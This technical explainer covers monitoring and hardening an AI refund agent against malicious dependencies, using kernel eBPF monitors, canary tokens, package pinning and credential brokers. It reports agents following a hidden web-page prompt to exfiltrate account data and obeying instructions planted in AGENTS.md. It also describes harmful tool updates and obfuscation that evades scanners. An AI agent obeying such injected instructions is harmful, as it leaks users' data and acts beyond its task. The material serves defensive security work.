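The malicious package in the refund agent can edit the agent's own trace, and the network logs show a connection but not what it carried. A monitor in the operating system can provide some of the missing evidence, because code in the agent's process normally can't alter the monitor. It records the model's tool calls and what the machine then did, so that someone can compare the two. In the refund run, the model called `issue_refund`. The machine connected to the payment company, as expected, and then to `stats.example.net`, which a refund does not require.

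Linking the two records is the hard part. Wong and Chen (2026) warn in *ExecWeave* that matching them by time alone is unsafe when several agents or processes run at once. They argue that a false attribution can do more damage than admitting that the source is unknown, because it blames one agent for what another did.

### Small programs in the kernel

A program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a server. The malicious package has to make these calls too, whatever it has replaced inside Python.

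eBPF, short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, explain the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

1. The administrator loads a small program and attaches it to an event, such as the start of a new process.
2. Before accepting the program, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it. The verifier rejects any program that it can't show will finish, stay within permitted memory and use the kernel's functions correctly.
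3. The kernel runs the accepted program every time the event occurs.
4. The program writes a short record to a buffer, and ordinary software outside the kernel collects it.

Loading or removing such a program requires administrator privileges. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel is trustworthy and that the attacker has no kernel-level privileges. A malicious package has the same permissions as the agent, so the assumption may fail if the shop runs its agent as root, the administrator account. The shop should run the agent under an ordinary account and send the monitor's records to another machine.

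### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to connect an agent's conversation with the model to its effects on the machine. The agent's code doesn't need to change. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It attaches probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions with which OpenSSL and similar libraries encrypt and decrypt traffic. The probes copy the agent's requests just before encryption and the model's replies just after decryption.
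2. Other probes record system calls that open files, start programs and make connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes it starts.
3. A matching program links the model's replies to those events. It checks whether the process belongs to the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.
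4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether anything looks suspicious.

In the one security test, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which the second model rated as a likely attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its task. The other two cases were about performance. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed search, and in the other, six coding agents delayed each other by locking files.

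The tool has become easier to use since then, but it still has blind spots. According to the project's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, some programs carry their own copy of the encryption library, which the tool must find before it can attach a probe. It can't trace the code editor Cursor this way. The documentation also warns that captured data can include prompts and responses. The shop would therefore have another store of refund notes to protect. By default, the tool saves recordings in the current directory, where the agent might be able to read them.

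### Labels that follow the data

AgentSight can lose track of an action that happens much later or in an unrelated process. AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented in autumn 2026, is meant to fix this. It reads traffic at the encryption library too, but it also gives each new prompt a number and attaches that number, as a label, to the thread that sent the prompt. (A thread is a line of work within a process, and one process can have many.)

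The label then spreads by fixed rules. A new process or thread inherits it from its parent. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Sockets, the endpoints of network connections, also carry labels. An independent new prompt gets a new label linked to the old one, which keeps separate tasks from merging.

Bao and colleagues tested two attacks whose steps were separated in time or ran in different processes. The first used the scheduled script that ordinary agent traces no longer follow once the agent has installed it. AgentLoupe used the label on the script to trace its later connection to the attacker back to the original request. In the second, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the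 two sessions through the label on the file.

Both teams measured how much longer an agent took with monitoring switched on. Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs of each task, and Bao and colleagues averaged five. The teams used different machines and somewhat different tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
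|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Monitoring can't really make a compilation faster, so the −0.1% gives an idea of the noise in these figures. The slowdown from the labels is clearest in compilation, which opens and writes many files. A refund agent spends much of its time waiting for the model and would probably slow down less, though neither team tested such an agent.

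Accuracy is a bigger unknown than speed. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe labels something it shouldn't or misses a link. They leave the accuracy of the language model that reads the results to future work. Two successful case studies don't show how many false alarms the tool would raise in a month of ordinary work.

### The refund call under both monitors

Neither paper tested a malicious dependency inside the agent's process. In the attacks they tested, the agent itself took the harmful step by running a command or writing a file. In the refund leak, the agent does nothing unusual, so the analysis below is inferred from the two designs.

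AgentSight would record the model's reply with the `issue_refund` call, the connection to the payment company and the connection to `stats.example.net`. Its three matching rules wouldn't separate the two connections very well. Both come from the agent's process. The copy leaves four seconds after the refund, which is outside the half-second window, but plenty of legitimate background work would be too. The model's output contains neither `stats.example.net` nor the payment company's address, which is in the shop's own code.

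The probes on the encryption library could provide much better evidence. They run whenever any code in the process uses that library, so they could capture the stolen copy with the bank account and the hospital note in plain text. This works only if the compromised package uses a copy of the library that has a probe attached and has not already encrypted the data.

The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 would have failed the second condition. Snyk found that it encrypted the stolen files with a fresh key, then encrypted that key so that only the attackers could recover it. It sent the archive with `curl`, a standard program for web requests. A probe on `curl`'s encryption library could have recorded the request's headers, one of which, according to Datadog Security Labs, gave the archive's name, `tpcp.tar.gz`, but the archive's contents would have been unreadable. Probes on system calls would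 also have recorded the malware starting `curl`. A refund agent has no reason to start `curl`, so a simple rule about which programs it may launch would have raised an alarm.

AgentLoupe uses keywords to recognise traffic with a model and keeps the text of only those messages, so it might discard the text of the copy. Its labels could still help if the package saved the arguments to a file for another program to send later, because both the file and the program that opened it would carry the label. Agent-Warden, built by Cui and colleagues, follows files in a similar way but doesn't record network connections. It slowed its test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

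| Evidence of the leak | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| The model's request for a refund | Yes, in plain text | Yes, in plain text with a label |
| Connection to `stats.example.net` | Yes, with the process and time | Yes, perhaps with the refund's label |
| The copied arguments | Only if the probes catch them before the package encrypts them | Perhaps, if the copy resembles model traffic |
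| A saved copy that an unrelated program sends later | The saving, but probably not the sending | Both, linked by the file's label |
| The package responsible | No | No |

The second row contains "perhaps" because the result depends on how the package works inside the process. If the malicious wrapper starts a new thread for each copy, that thread inherits the label of the refund in progress. If one background thread has been running since the agent started, the refund note reaches it through shared memory, and AgentLoupe has no rule for that. The connection could then carry no label, or the label of another customer's conversation. In any case, one label couldn't correctly describe a batch of 66 refunds sent together.

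Even a correct label can mislead an investigator, because it would tie the connection to the customer's message and the model's reply. The package that made the connection has no entry of its own in the record, so the investigator might conclude that the customer had tricked the model.

Wong and Chen ran into the same limit in a test with no attacker. They monitored a group of AI agents built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, and all three agent-to-process references pointed to the same process. They also caution that file and network activity close together doesn't prove that data left the machine.

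### Which package made the connection

Data from the kernel can sometimes identify the package behind a system call. When a program makes the call, the monitor can also record the call stack, the chain of functions that led to it. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) uses this method for Go programs. It translates each address in the stack into a function and its package, skips Go's standard library, and attributes the system call to the first third-party package or application code it finds.

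GoLeash judges each package separately. In a test on five real Go projects, including Kubernetes, with malicious behaviour planted in their dependencies, it identified the malicious packages in 98% of cases, against 32% for less fine-grained monitoring. The gain comes from the kind of case that AgentSight and AgentLoupe cannot handle.

GoLeash doesn't transfer directly to the refund agent, though. Go compiles a program's packages into machine code, so the monitor can match the kernel's record of the stack to them. A Python program runs inside an interpreter, whose own functions fill much of the stack, and the monitor needs extra work to recover the Python functions. The malicious package may also send the stolen arguments through `requests`, which would then be the nearest outside package on the stack. GoLeash saves the whole chain of packages, and an investigator would need to read all of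 it.

### Comparing destinations before and after an update

The shop may not need to know which package opened a connection if it can tell that the connection is new. Before a package update, it can list the servers the agent contacts, then compare this baseline with the servers the agent contacts afterwards. The method suits the refund agent because it contacts only a few servers: the model provider, the payment company, a database and perhaps a monitoring service. An agent that browses the web has no useful baseline because it contacts new servers all day.

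StepSecurity's Harden-Runner learns which network destinations a build pipeline normally contacts and raises an alarm when the pipeline contacts a new one. By default, according to StepSecurity's *Baseline*, it learns from 100 runs before raising alarms. If a new destination joins the list, the baseline counts as unstable until 50 runs pass without another change. StepSecurity credits this method with exposing the 2025 compromise of `tj-actions/changed-files`, an add-on for GitHub's build service.

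Harden-Runner doesn't raise this alarm during the waiting periods, when a baseline is still forming or unstable. If an update adds a legitimate new server on Monday and a malicious package starts sending data on Tuesday, the first change could suppress the alarm for the second under the default settings. A team should read the list of recent changes after every update, even if no alarm has gone off.

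False alarms are common, and some are hard to tell from an attack. On 28 April 2025, Harden-Runner began to flag an unfamiliar GitHub address in the build jobs of several unrelated customers at once. Akhigbe (2025), in *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic to Across Multiple Customers*, reports that StepSecurity had to ask GitHub, which confirmed that it had started delivering release files from that address. StepSecurity's *How should I reduce the number of Harden-Runner anomalous endpoint alerts* lists other causes, including delivery networks that keep changing their subdomains, jobs that rarely run, and dependency updates that add network calls. False alarms from updates are a particular problem for the shop, because that is when it most wants a clear answer.

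StepSecurity suggests silencing repeated alarms with wildcards such as `*.amazonaws.com`. That would stop many false alarms, but a thief can also rent a server or storage from Amazon. Akhigbe notes that in the `tj-actions` attack the malicious code came from a subdomain covered by the same wildcard as GitHub's legitimate new address. A narrower rule takes more work but is probably worth it for an agent with so few destinations.

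The shop can remove many false alarms by running the old and new builds side by side for a few days, each with a share of the real customers:

1. It records the destinations of both builds with the same monitor.
2. It sets aside anything new that appears in both, such as a payment company's new address.
3. It investigates anything that only the new build contacts, starting with the package's release notes and source code.
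4. It checks when someone registered each unfamiliar domain. The domain that received the stolen LiteLLM data was one day old when the malicious versions came out, according to Snyk.

This exposes some real customers to the new build, so it only supplements sandbox testing. A three-day comparison would also miss a malicious release that waits a week before sending anything. And there is no new destination to find if the stolen data leaves through a service already on the list, as it did when `postmark-mcp` added a recipient to emails.

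A team can reconstruct more of an attack by combining monitoring sources than by perfecting one. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven supply-chain attacks and collected 11 types of monitoring data. The best single source recovered less than 40% of the expected attack steps. Two complementary sources improved the reconstruction by about 1.6 times, and the choice of sources mattered more than the number. For the refund agent, a list of destinations and a record of which process contacted them would be a sensible pair.

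### Canary values in the arguments

A canary value can reveal a theft even if the data left by a route that nobody was monitoring. The operator plants a fake secret that has no legitimate use and watches for any use of it. *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes several kinds, including database records that normal queries never return, domain names that trigger an alert when someone looks them up, and fake email addresses that should never receive mail.

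To put a canary into a tool call, the shop can invent a customer who regularly asks the real agent for a small refund. The customer's bank account should be a real one that the shop owns, so that the payment goes through. If the account number were monitored, the refund itself would set off the alert. For example, the card number described in Canarytokens' *Credit Card Canarytoken* triggers an alert whenever someone tries to charge it.

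The note is a better place for the canary. The invented customer could give an email address that the shop uses nowhere else, or appear to have pasted in a cloud key by mistake. The key grants no access, but its owner gets an alert when someone tries to use it. The model may not always copy the value into the note, so the shop should check that the canary reached the call.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how a planted AWS key, or canary, exposed a theft. In April 2025 an attacker stole secrets from the build jobs of Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, and ran a program called TruffleHog to find out which of them worked. Testing the planted key set off an alert, and the company contained the intrusion within minutes. The choice of canary mattered because TruffleHog can recognise some free ones without testing them.

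An alert proves that somebody obtained the planted value, but not that a package copied it. The email address in the refund note passes through the chat system, the agent, any router, the model provider and the payment company, and it may also be in the traces. Grafana Labs advises using each token in only one place, and Thinkst's *Swipe right on our new credit card tokens* (2023) makes the same point about planted card numbers, where the alert identifies the database that leaked.

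A value in a tool call passes through several systems, but the shop can narrow down where it leaked. It can use a new canary value for each build of the agent, so that an alert points to a particular period and set of packages. Its own code can also add a second canary after the model replies. If the code keeps that value out of the result sent back to the model, it never reaches the model provider or a router. If somebody then uses the second canary, the leak was probably in the agent's process, in its logs or at the payment company.

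Most research on canaries for agents addresses a different leak. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) places them in the text the model reads, to find out whether an attacker can make the model reveal secrets in its answers. The paper explicitly leaves out compromised runtimes and credentials in tool-call arguments.

Staff can set off canaries by accident, as some did at Grafana Labs before the company announced the scheme, but those alerts are easy to clear up by asking the person concerned. A lack of alerts is much harder to interpret because, as in the router study, a canary reveals a theft only if the thief uses the planted value.

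More canaries help less than one might expect. Suppose a thief copies every refund call and eventually uses 1% of the email addresses, chosen at random. If the shop has planted 30 addresses, the chance that the thief uses none of them is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The shop would hear nothing in about three cases out of four, although the thief had taken everything.

In a later theft, in May 2026, an attacker copied all of Grafana Labs' code repositories using a credential that the company had missed when replacing stolen ones. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the copying began on 14 May, and the security team learned of it on 16 May from a ransom demand. By its own count, the company had planted tens of thousands of canaries by then, but the review doesn't mention them, so the thief may have missed them, recognised them or had no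 reason to try them.

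## Checking packages before they run

A monitor or a canary value can reveal a leak only after the malicious package has started to run. The shop can also check packages before it installs them. Some checks confirm which file the shop is getting, while others try the harder task of finding out what the code does.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version pin | The installer fetches the chosen version | Which of that version's files arrives, and whether it is harmful |
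| File hash | The file is identical to one the team recorded earlier | Whether that earlier file was harmful |
| Lock file | The versions and hashes of every package in the dependency tree | Anything the team installs another way |
| Waiting period | Nobody got the release removed during the wait | Harm that nobody has noticed yet |
| Publisher attestation | A particular build pipeline published the file | Whether an attacker controlled the pipeline |
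| Build provenance | Where and from what source the build service made the file | Whether the source or the build instructions were harmful |

### Pins, hashes and lock files

With an exact pin such as `litellm==1.106.2`, the installer ignores newer versions. This pin would have kept the shop from receiving the malicious 1.107.0 in October, and a pin to an older version would have kept out the March releases.

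Many of LiteLLM's users had no pin. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and machines downloaded the two March releases more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, which came 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. (This figure should replace the 40 minutes that Dholakia and Jaff gave, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself.) PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, so the share that fetched a malicious version was roughly:

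119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152 minutes) ≈ 0.46

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned. Many of those installations were automated, so the share of companies that didn't pin LiteLLM could be quite different.

A single version number can cover several files, such as a source archive and separate wheels for Windows and Linux. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could once add another file to a release that was years old, and a team that had pinned that exact version might then have installed it. In July 2026 PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post quoted on the software developer Willison's personal blog. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

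File hashes give better protection. The team records the hash of its chosen file, and the installer rejects any file that differs by even one byte. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for the versions it had audited, so users could check their copies. But a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe. If a developer had recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.107.0 at noon UTC on 21 October, it would have been the hash of the malware, and the malware would have passed a later check.

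A lock file applies both checks to the whole dependency tree. For the refund agent, it would cover `requests-toolbelt` and `zstandard`, which the shop did not request by name. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` create these files. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it contains versions but no hashes.

Software often reaches a machine by routes that the lock file doesn't cover. The unpinned Trivy scanner behind the March attack came through the operating system's package manager, so locking LiteLLM's Python packages would have made no difference. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that LiteLLM's pipeline didn't check the scanner's hash.

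A Python lock file also has no effect on a prebuilt Docker image, and the October malware spread through moving image tags too. A team can avoid such tags by requesting an image by its digest, a hash of the image. Once the malware has run, restoring the old pin is not enough. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean machine-learning forum, warns affected users to delete the malicious files before they reinstall 1.106.2 and to replace every secret the machine could reach.

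### Waiting before adopting a release

A lock file keeps the agent on known files until someone updates it. As one precaution when choosing a new release, the team can ignore any that is too recent. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and uses three days as its example. The installers `uv` and `pip` both have a setting for it.

On 17 November, an installer set to skip releases less than three days old would have ignored both malicious versions of `agent-framework` and chosen 1.26.0, which according to Read was five days old. The malicious versions disappeared within the hour. The same setting would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages in March and October, since PyPI blocked them in less than three hours each time. It might not have kept out `postmark-mcp`, whose first malicious version may have been available for as long as eight days.

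Waiting helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. In March, PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Wang reports that in October LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release after about 80 minutes. Those packages were popular, and the March malware had crashed a user's machine. A release that quietly copied refund notes might attract no reports for weeks, so the quick removal of the known credential stealers is a poor guide to how long the shop should wait.

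Waiting also creates a free-rider problem. If every user waited three days, nobody's machine would crash on the first day and expose an attack, so discovery would depend on people who scan new uploads. PyPI works with such researchers, and their reports triggered an automatic quarantine of `telnyx`, another package that attackers compromised in March. The quarantine still came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

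### Who published the file, and from what source

PyPI advises projects to replace long-lived publishing tokens with Trusted Publishers, which gives a project's build service a short-lived token for each release. Trusted Publishers also lets projects publish attestations, signed statements that link a file to the pipeline that published it. Build provenance adds a signed record of what source the build service used and how it built the file.

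An attestation check could have stopped the March releases, because the attackers uploaded them with a stolen token and bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline. But users could not have required an attestation, because LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack. The malicious `agent-framework` releases probably bypassed Microsoft's pipeline too. If they did, and if Microsoft's genuine releases carried attestations, a user who required one from that pipeline would have rejected the malicious ones.

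The compromised October release of LiteLLM would have passed a signature check, because the company's own pipeline built and signed it. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties each signature to the pipeline's identity. This protects against key theft, which the October attack did not require.

Detailed provenance records might have helped in the October attack. The attacker had made the release process fetch its package from a malicious repository. A record that listed this repository would have revealed the change to anyone who knew which repository to expect, but it would have looked correct if it listed only the repository that held the release instructions.

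A team can also compare the published package with the project's public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai on the March attack, warns that risk rises when the two don't match. (Mozilla.ai offers a competing library.) This check would have flagged all three attacks, because none of the malicious packages matched the public source.

Comparing a package with its public source takes some work, because legitimate packages often contain generated or compiled files that are not in the repository. The comparison does not reveal an attack if the attacker changed the public source itself.

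### A harmful update to an approved tool

A user may approve an agent's tool once and then receive many later versions of it. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of those versions is harmful in seven agent frameworks: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In these frameworks, a tool can keep the permissions a user granted it even after its code changes. Some frameworks ask the user to confirm each call, but the user approves it without anyone examining the new code.

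The main experiment went like this:

1. The researchers wrote a harmless tool that tidies text in Markdown, a simple formatting language. An automated reviewer approved it. (The researchers added this reviewer themselves, because the frameworks don't include one by default.)
2. They replaced the tool with a second version that had the same name, description, arguments and normal output. The new code also performed a harmful action during each call. Nobody repeated the review.
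3. The agent received a request to clean up a text and called the tool as usual.
4. The researchers checked whether the agent had delivered the cleaned text. Separately, they looked for evidence of the harmful action outside the agent, such as data arriving at a test server.

The harmful action had one of three goals:

- **Disclosure:** read a separate file of fake credentials and send its contents to the test server.
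- **Unauthorised action:** place an order through a test service, although the user had asked only for clean text.
- **File modification:** overwrite a research note, changing its status from "retained" to "altered".

The researchers planned 100 tasks for each combination of framework and goal, or 2,100 in all. They report that the attack succeeded in 100.0% of tasks and that the agent delivered the correct text in 99.6%. (Their detailed results include two failed attacks, so the first figure is really 99.9%.)

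The attack's success depended on its timing and method. When the researchers submitted the harmful code for the initial review, the reviewer blocked it in every round. They also tried an update that left the tool's code harmless but put a request for an extra, harmful call in its description. That attack succeeded in only 20.2% of tasks because the model often ignored the request.

Across the whole evaluation, which also varied the model and the tool, Kan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 97.6% and a task completion rate of 95.9%. Some of the additional failures were ordinary mistakes by the model. In 33 calls to a tool that calculates statistics from a table, the model supplied badly formatted data, and the tool stopped before calculating the statistics or running the harmful code.

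The study tested tools rather than library dependencies, and its disclosure test took a separate file rather than the tool's arguments, so it doesn't measure how often a compromised `zstandard` could steal refund notes. It does show that normal results are no evidence that an update is harmless. Taking the arguments would probably have been easier than taking the file, since the tool already receives them.

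Kan and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a hash of the tool's code and the exact dependencies it uses. Any change to either would require a new review. For the shop, a new version of `zstandard` would count as a change to the refund tool, even if nobody had edited `issue_refund`.

### What a review of the update can find

Requiring a new review helps only if the reviewer can tell a harmful update from ordinary maintenance. Kan and colleagues tried measuring how much the file had changed, having a model read the code, and running the update in a sandbox.

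To measure change they used TLSH, a kind of hash that comes out similar for similar files. The check calculates the distance *d* between the hashes of the old and new files and compares it with a threshold *t*:

- If *d* < *t*, allow the update.
- If *d* ≥ *t*, block it.

No distance threshold separated the harmful updates in the test from the harmless ones. The 40 harmless updates had distances from 1 to 221, and the three harmful ones had distances of 145 (unauthorised order), 156 (disclosure) and 233 (file modification). A threshold of 233 let through all 40 harmless updates, along with two of the harmful ones. A threshold of 145 blocked every harmful update but also 22 harmless ones, including all 20 that added a feature.

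Small changes can also be harmful. In a separate check, Kan and colleagues made a harmful change to one file of GitHub's MCP server, and the distance was only 3. Between two genuine releases of that server, 16 of the 17 changed files had distances from 1 to 14.

The code review combined one component of Cisco's MCP Scanner with a language model. It rejected 98.3% of harmful updates when the code was readable. When the researchers obfuscated the code, rewriting it to work the same but be hard to read, the rejection rate fell to 6.7%. With the review in place, the attack still succeeded in 85.0% of tasks that used obfuscated code.

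Two other scanners seemed to react more to how the code looked than to what it did. SkillFortify rejected every readable update, harmful or harmless, and accepted every obfuscated one. NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the reverse. The comparison included only three harmful and 20 harmless updates in each form.

The shop could refuse all obfuscated code, which would be a reasonable rule for open-source packages. The rule would not be enough, because many Python packages contain compiled code, which is also unreadable as text. LiteLLM describes the October malware as compiled.

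Sandboxed audits did better. The auditor ran each tool in isolation and raised an alarm if the tool did something outside its stated purpose. It caught all 30 harmful updates in the standard test and raised no false alarms on 30 harmless versions. Obfuscation made no difference, because the auditor watched what the code did. But an audit can't observe behaviour that doesn't occur during the test, and the auditor missed harmful actions for this reason in further tests. An audit of the refund agent should at least include realistic refunds, since code that copies arguments has nothing to copy until the agent makes a tool call.

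Kan and colleagues also worry about the cost of repeated audits. In a test with long documents, an audit took an average of 113 seconds and cost about $0.007 in model fees. At those rates, the shop could audit 40 updates in about 75 minutes for 28 cents, so incomplete coverage looks like a much bigger problem than cost. (Auditing a whole agent would take longer than auditing one text-cleaning tool.)

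### Scanners on 7,027 malicious tools

Hu and colleagues tested scanners on a far larger collection of malicious tools. They had language models write 1,300 standalone tools that only cause harm, and added similar code to 5,727 real tools. The collection covers 13 kinds of harm, from deleting files to slowing the agent down. In one kind, which closely resembles the theft of tool-call arguments, the tool sends the arguments it receives to an outside server. To count false alarms, Hu and colleagues also scanned 1,147 repositories of real tools that they believed to be clean.

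VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep search source code for suspicious patterns. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup are made for agent tools and use language models to read the code. In the table, the rates for all kinds of harm and for clean repositories are averages of the separate rates that Hu and colleagues give.

| Scanner | All harms, standalone: missed | All harms, embedded: missed | Arguments sent out, standalone: missed | Arguments sent out, embedded: missed | Clean repositories flagged |
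|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 50% | 17% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 100% | 63% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 29% | 47% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 5% | 14% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 96% | 66% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 5% | 9% | 66% |

VirusTotal raised no false alarms but missed almost all the malicious tools, presumably because antivirus programs rely heavily on recognising known malware and these tools were new. Bandit missed relatively few of the embedded tools but flagged 63% of the clean repositories. Hu and colleagues think false alarms partly explain why several scanners did better on embedded code than on standalone code, because those scanners tended to flag the real tools even without the malicious code. Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools from the clean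 set that at least one scanner had flagged, and found nothing clearly malicious.

Using all six scanners together gave the best accuracy in the study, 81.4%, but about 86% of the samples were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher. Nearly all of an organization's updates are harmless. If it checked 40 clean packages and the false-alarm rate were the same as in the study, the six scanners would flag about 26 of them.

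Cisco's scanner is the most promising for this theft, since it caught most tools that sent out their arguments and rarely flagged a clean repository. But it missed 99% of the standalone tools that saved their arguments to a local file for later. Kan and colleagues also found that a component of the same product did badly on obfuscated code, although they paired it with a different model. An alarm from this scanner is therefore worth investigating, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a package is safe.

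### When a security fix cannot wait

All these checks delay updates, including updates that fix serious flaws. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes two such flaws in LiteLLM's proxy. One let an outsider open a session with the proxy's MCP service using an invented token, and it affected hundreds of proxies on the public internet. The other let a logged-in user run code with full administrator rights. Nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 public installations accepted a default master key or required no login, so needing a login was not much of an obstacle on those proxies.

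Someone who can run code on the proxy can read the tool calls that pass through it. If the shop used such a proxy and postponed the fix for fear of a malicious release, an intruder could steal the same refund notes.

A pin can also keep a team on a vulnerable version. Version 1.83.7 of LiteLLM fixed a flaw in the code that checks API keys. The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the clean releases just before the March attack. A team that had avoided the malware by staying on one of those releases still needed to upgrade.

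Publishing a fix can put users who haven't upgraded at greater risk, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that AI agents let attackers do this before many users upgrade. LiteLLM now distributes fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them. Organisations that use the registry gain time to upgrade. Everyone else remains vulnerable until the public release, though attackers have no published fix to study before then.

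The most sensible arrangement is to wait before installing routine releases but not security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose dependency updates, make this exception by default. PyPI also recommends that teams scan for known vulnerabilities, so they notice when a fix exists.

The exception should apply only to the version that the security advisory lists as fixed. If the team lifted the wait and requested the newest version, it might get a later release that nobody has examined. PyPI's example avoids this by lifting the wait for a single command that requests an exact version. The shop can then record the file's hash and run test refunds in a sandbox before the new build handles customers.

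The time available to check an update depends on who can reach the flaw it fixes. A proxy open to the internet may need the fix within hours, but a fix for a package that handles only the shop's own data can usually wait the three days.

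## Limiting what a compromised library can read and send

A malicious package may pass every check and run inside the refund agent. For this case, Kan and colleagues recommend limiting the code's permissions and controlling its access to the machine and the network. The shop can also keep sensitive values out of the agent's process, so the package has less to copy.

### A refund call without the bank account

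The original `issue_refund` call contains a customer number, a bank account, an amount and a free-text note. The model can decide to refund a lost parcel without any of these. The shop can replace most of them with an opaque reference, a random string that only the issuing service can match to the original values.

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "refund_ref": "rf_9KQ2T7XM4B",
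    "reason": "parcel_lost"
  }
}
```

A separate refund service, with its own machine and its own packages, does the rest:

1. When the customer asks for a refund, the shop's website shows her a form. She enters her sister's account number there, and the form sends it straight to the refund service.
2. The service stores the account with the customer number, the order and the amount. It creates a reference that is good for one refund within an hour, and the website adds only that reference to the conversation.
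3. The model calls `issue_refund` with the reference and one of a few permitted reasons.
4. The service checks that nobody has used the reference, that it hasn't expired and that the order qualifies for a refund. A large refund waits for a member of staff.
5. The service pays the sister with its own payment credentials and returns "accepted".

The service must check the agent's claims against the shop's own records, because a compromised agent can claim anything. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) applies the same rule to requests for credentials. The agent must state its reason for requesting access, but the software that decides must ignore that reason and keeps it only for investigators.

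Small mistakes can undo the design. If the service repeats the account number in an error message, the number passes back through the library. If the service offers a function that turns a reference back into an account number, a malicious package can call it with the agent's permissions. The reference also has to be random, because a thief could guess one calculated from a short customer number.

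| Data | Original call | Reworked call |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number | In the arguments | Only if it appears in the chat |
| Sister's bank account | In the arguments | Only if the customer types it into the chat |
| Amount | In the arguments | Only if somebody mentions it in the chat |
| Hospital stay | In the note | Not in the arguments, but still in the chat |
| Payment credentials | In the agent's process | In the refund service |
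| Reason and time of the refund | Yes | Yes |
| The reference | None | Yes, though only the refund service accepts it |

The customer mentioned the hospital stay in conversation, so a compromised package that wraps the model client can read it there, however narrow the tool's schema is. A program in front of the agent could replace account numbers in the chat with references, because the numbers have a fixed format, but it would often miss a sentence about a hospital. The form helps a little, since a customer who can enter her sister's account there has less reason to explain her request.

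The narrower schema also makes unusual refunds harder to understand, because staff who used to read the notes must now open the chat. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a shop with thousands of routine refunds, but an agent that writes medical referrals could hardly replace its free text with a list of reasons.

### Secret brokers and short-lived credentials

The agent may still need credentials for other services, such as the parcel company. A secret broker is a service that stores such credentials and gives the agent limited use of them. Hartman's proposal, an individual draft from March 2026 with no standing as an internet standard, compares three designs.

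With a proxy, the agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the real credential and forwards the request. With short-lived tokens, the broker issues a credential that works for seconds or minutes, and the agent contacts the service directly. For services that offer only permanent keys, the broker can hand over the key and schedule its revocation. Hartman discourages this last design, because the key stays valid if the revocation fails.

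Hartman prefers short-lived tokens where a service supports them, because a proxy slows every request and the whole system can fail if the proxy does. But agentgateway (2026), a project that builds such a proxy, argues that even a short-lived token is a reusable secret in the agent's memory.

Either design would have protected against the credential thefts of 2026 much better than permanent keys did. The October attacker was trying stolen AWS logins about four and a half hours after uploading the malicious LiteLLM release, and a five-minute token would have expired by then. But a compromised package that stays in the process can copy each new token as it arrives and use it immediately, so the proxy is the safer choice for the refund agent, whose traffic is light.

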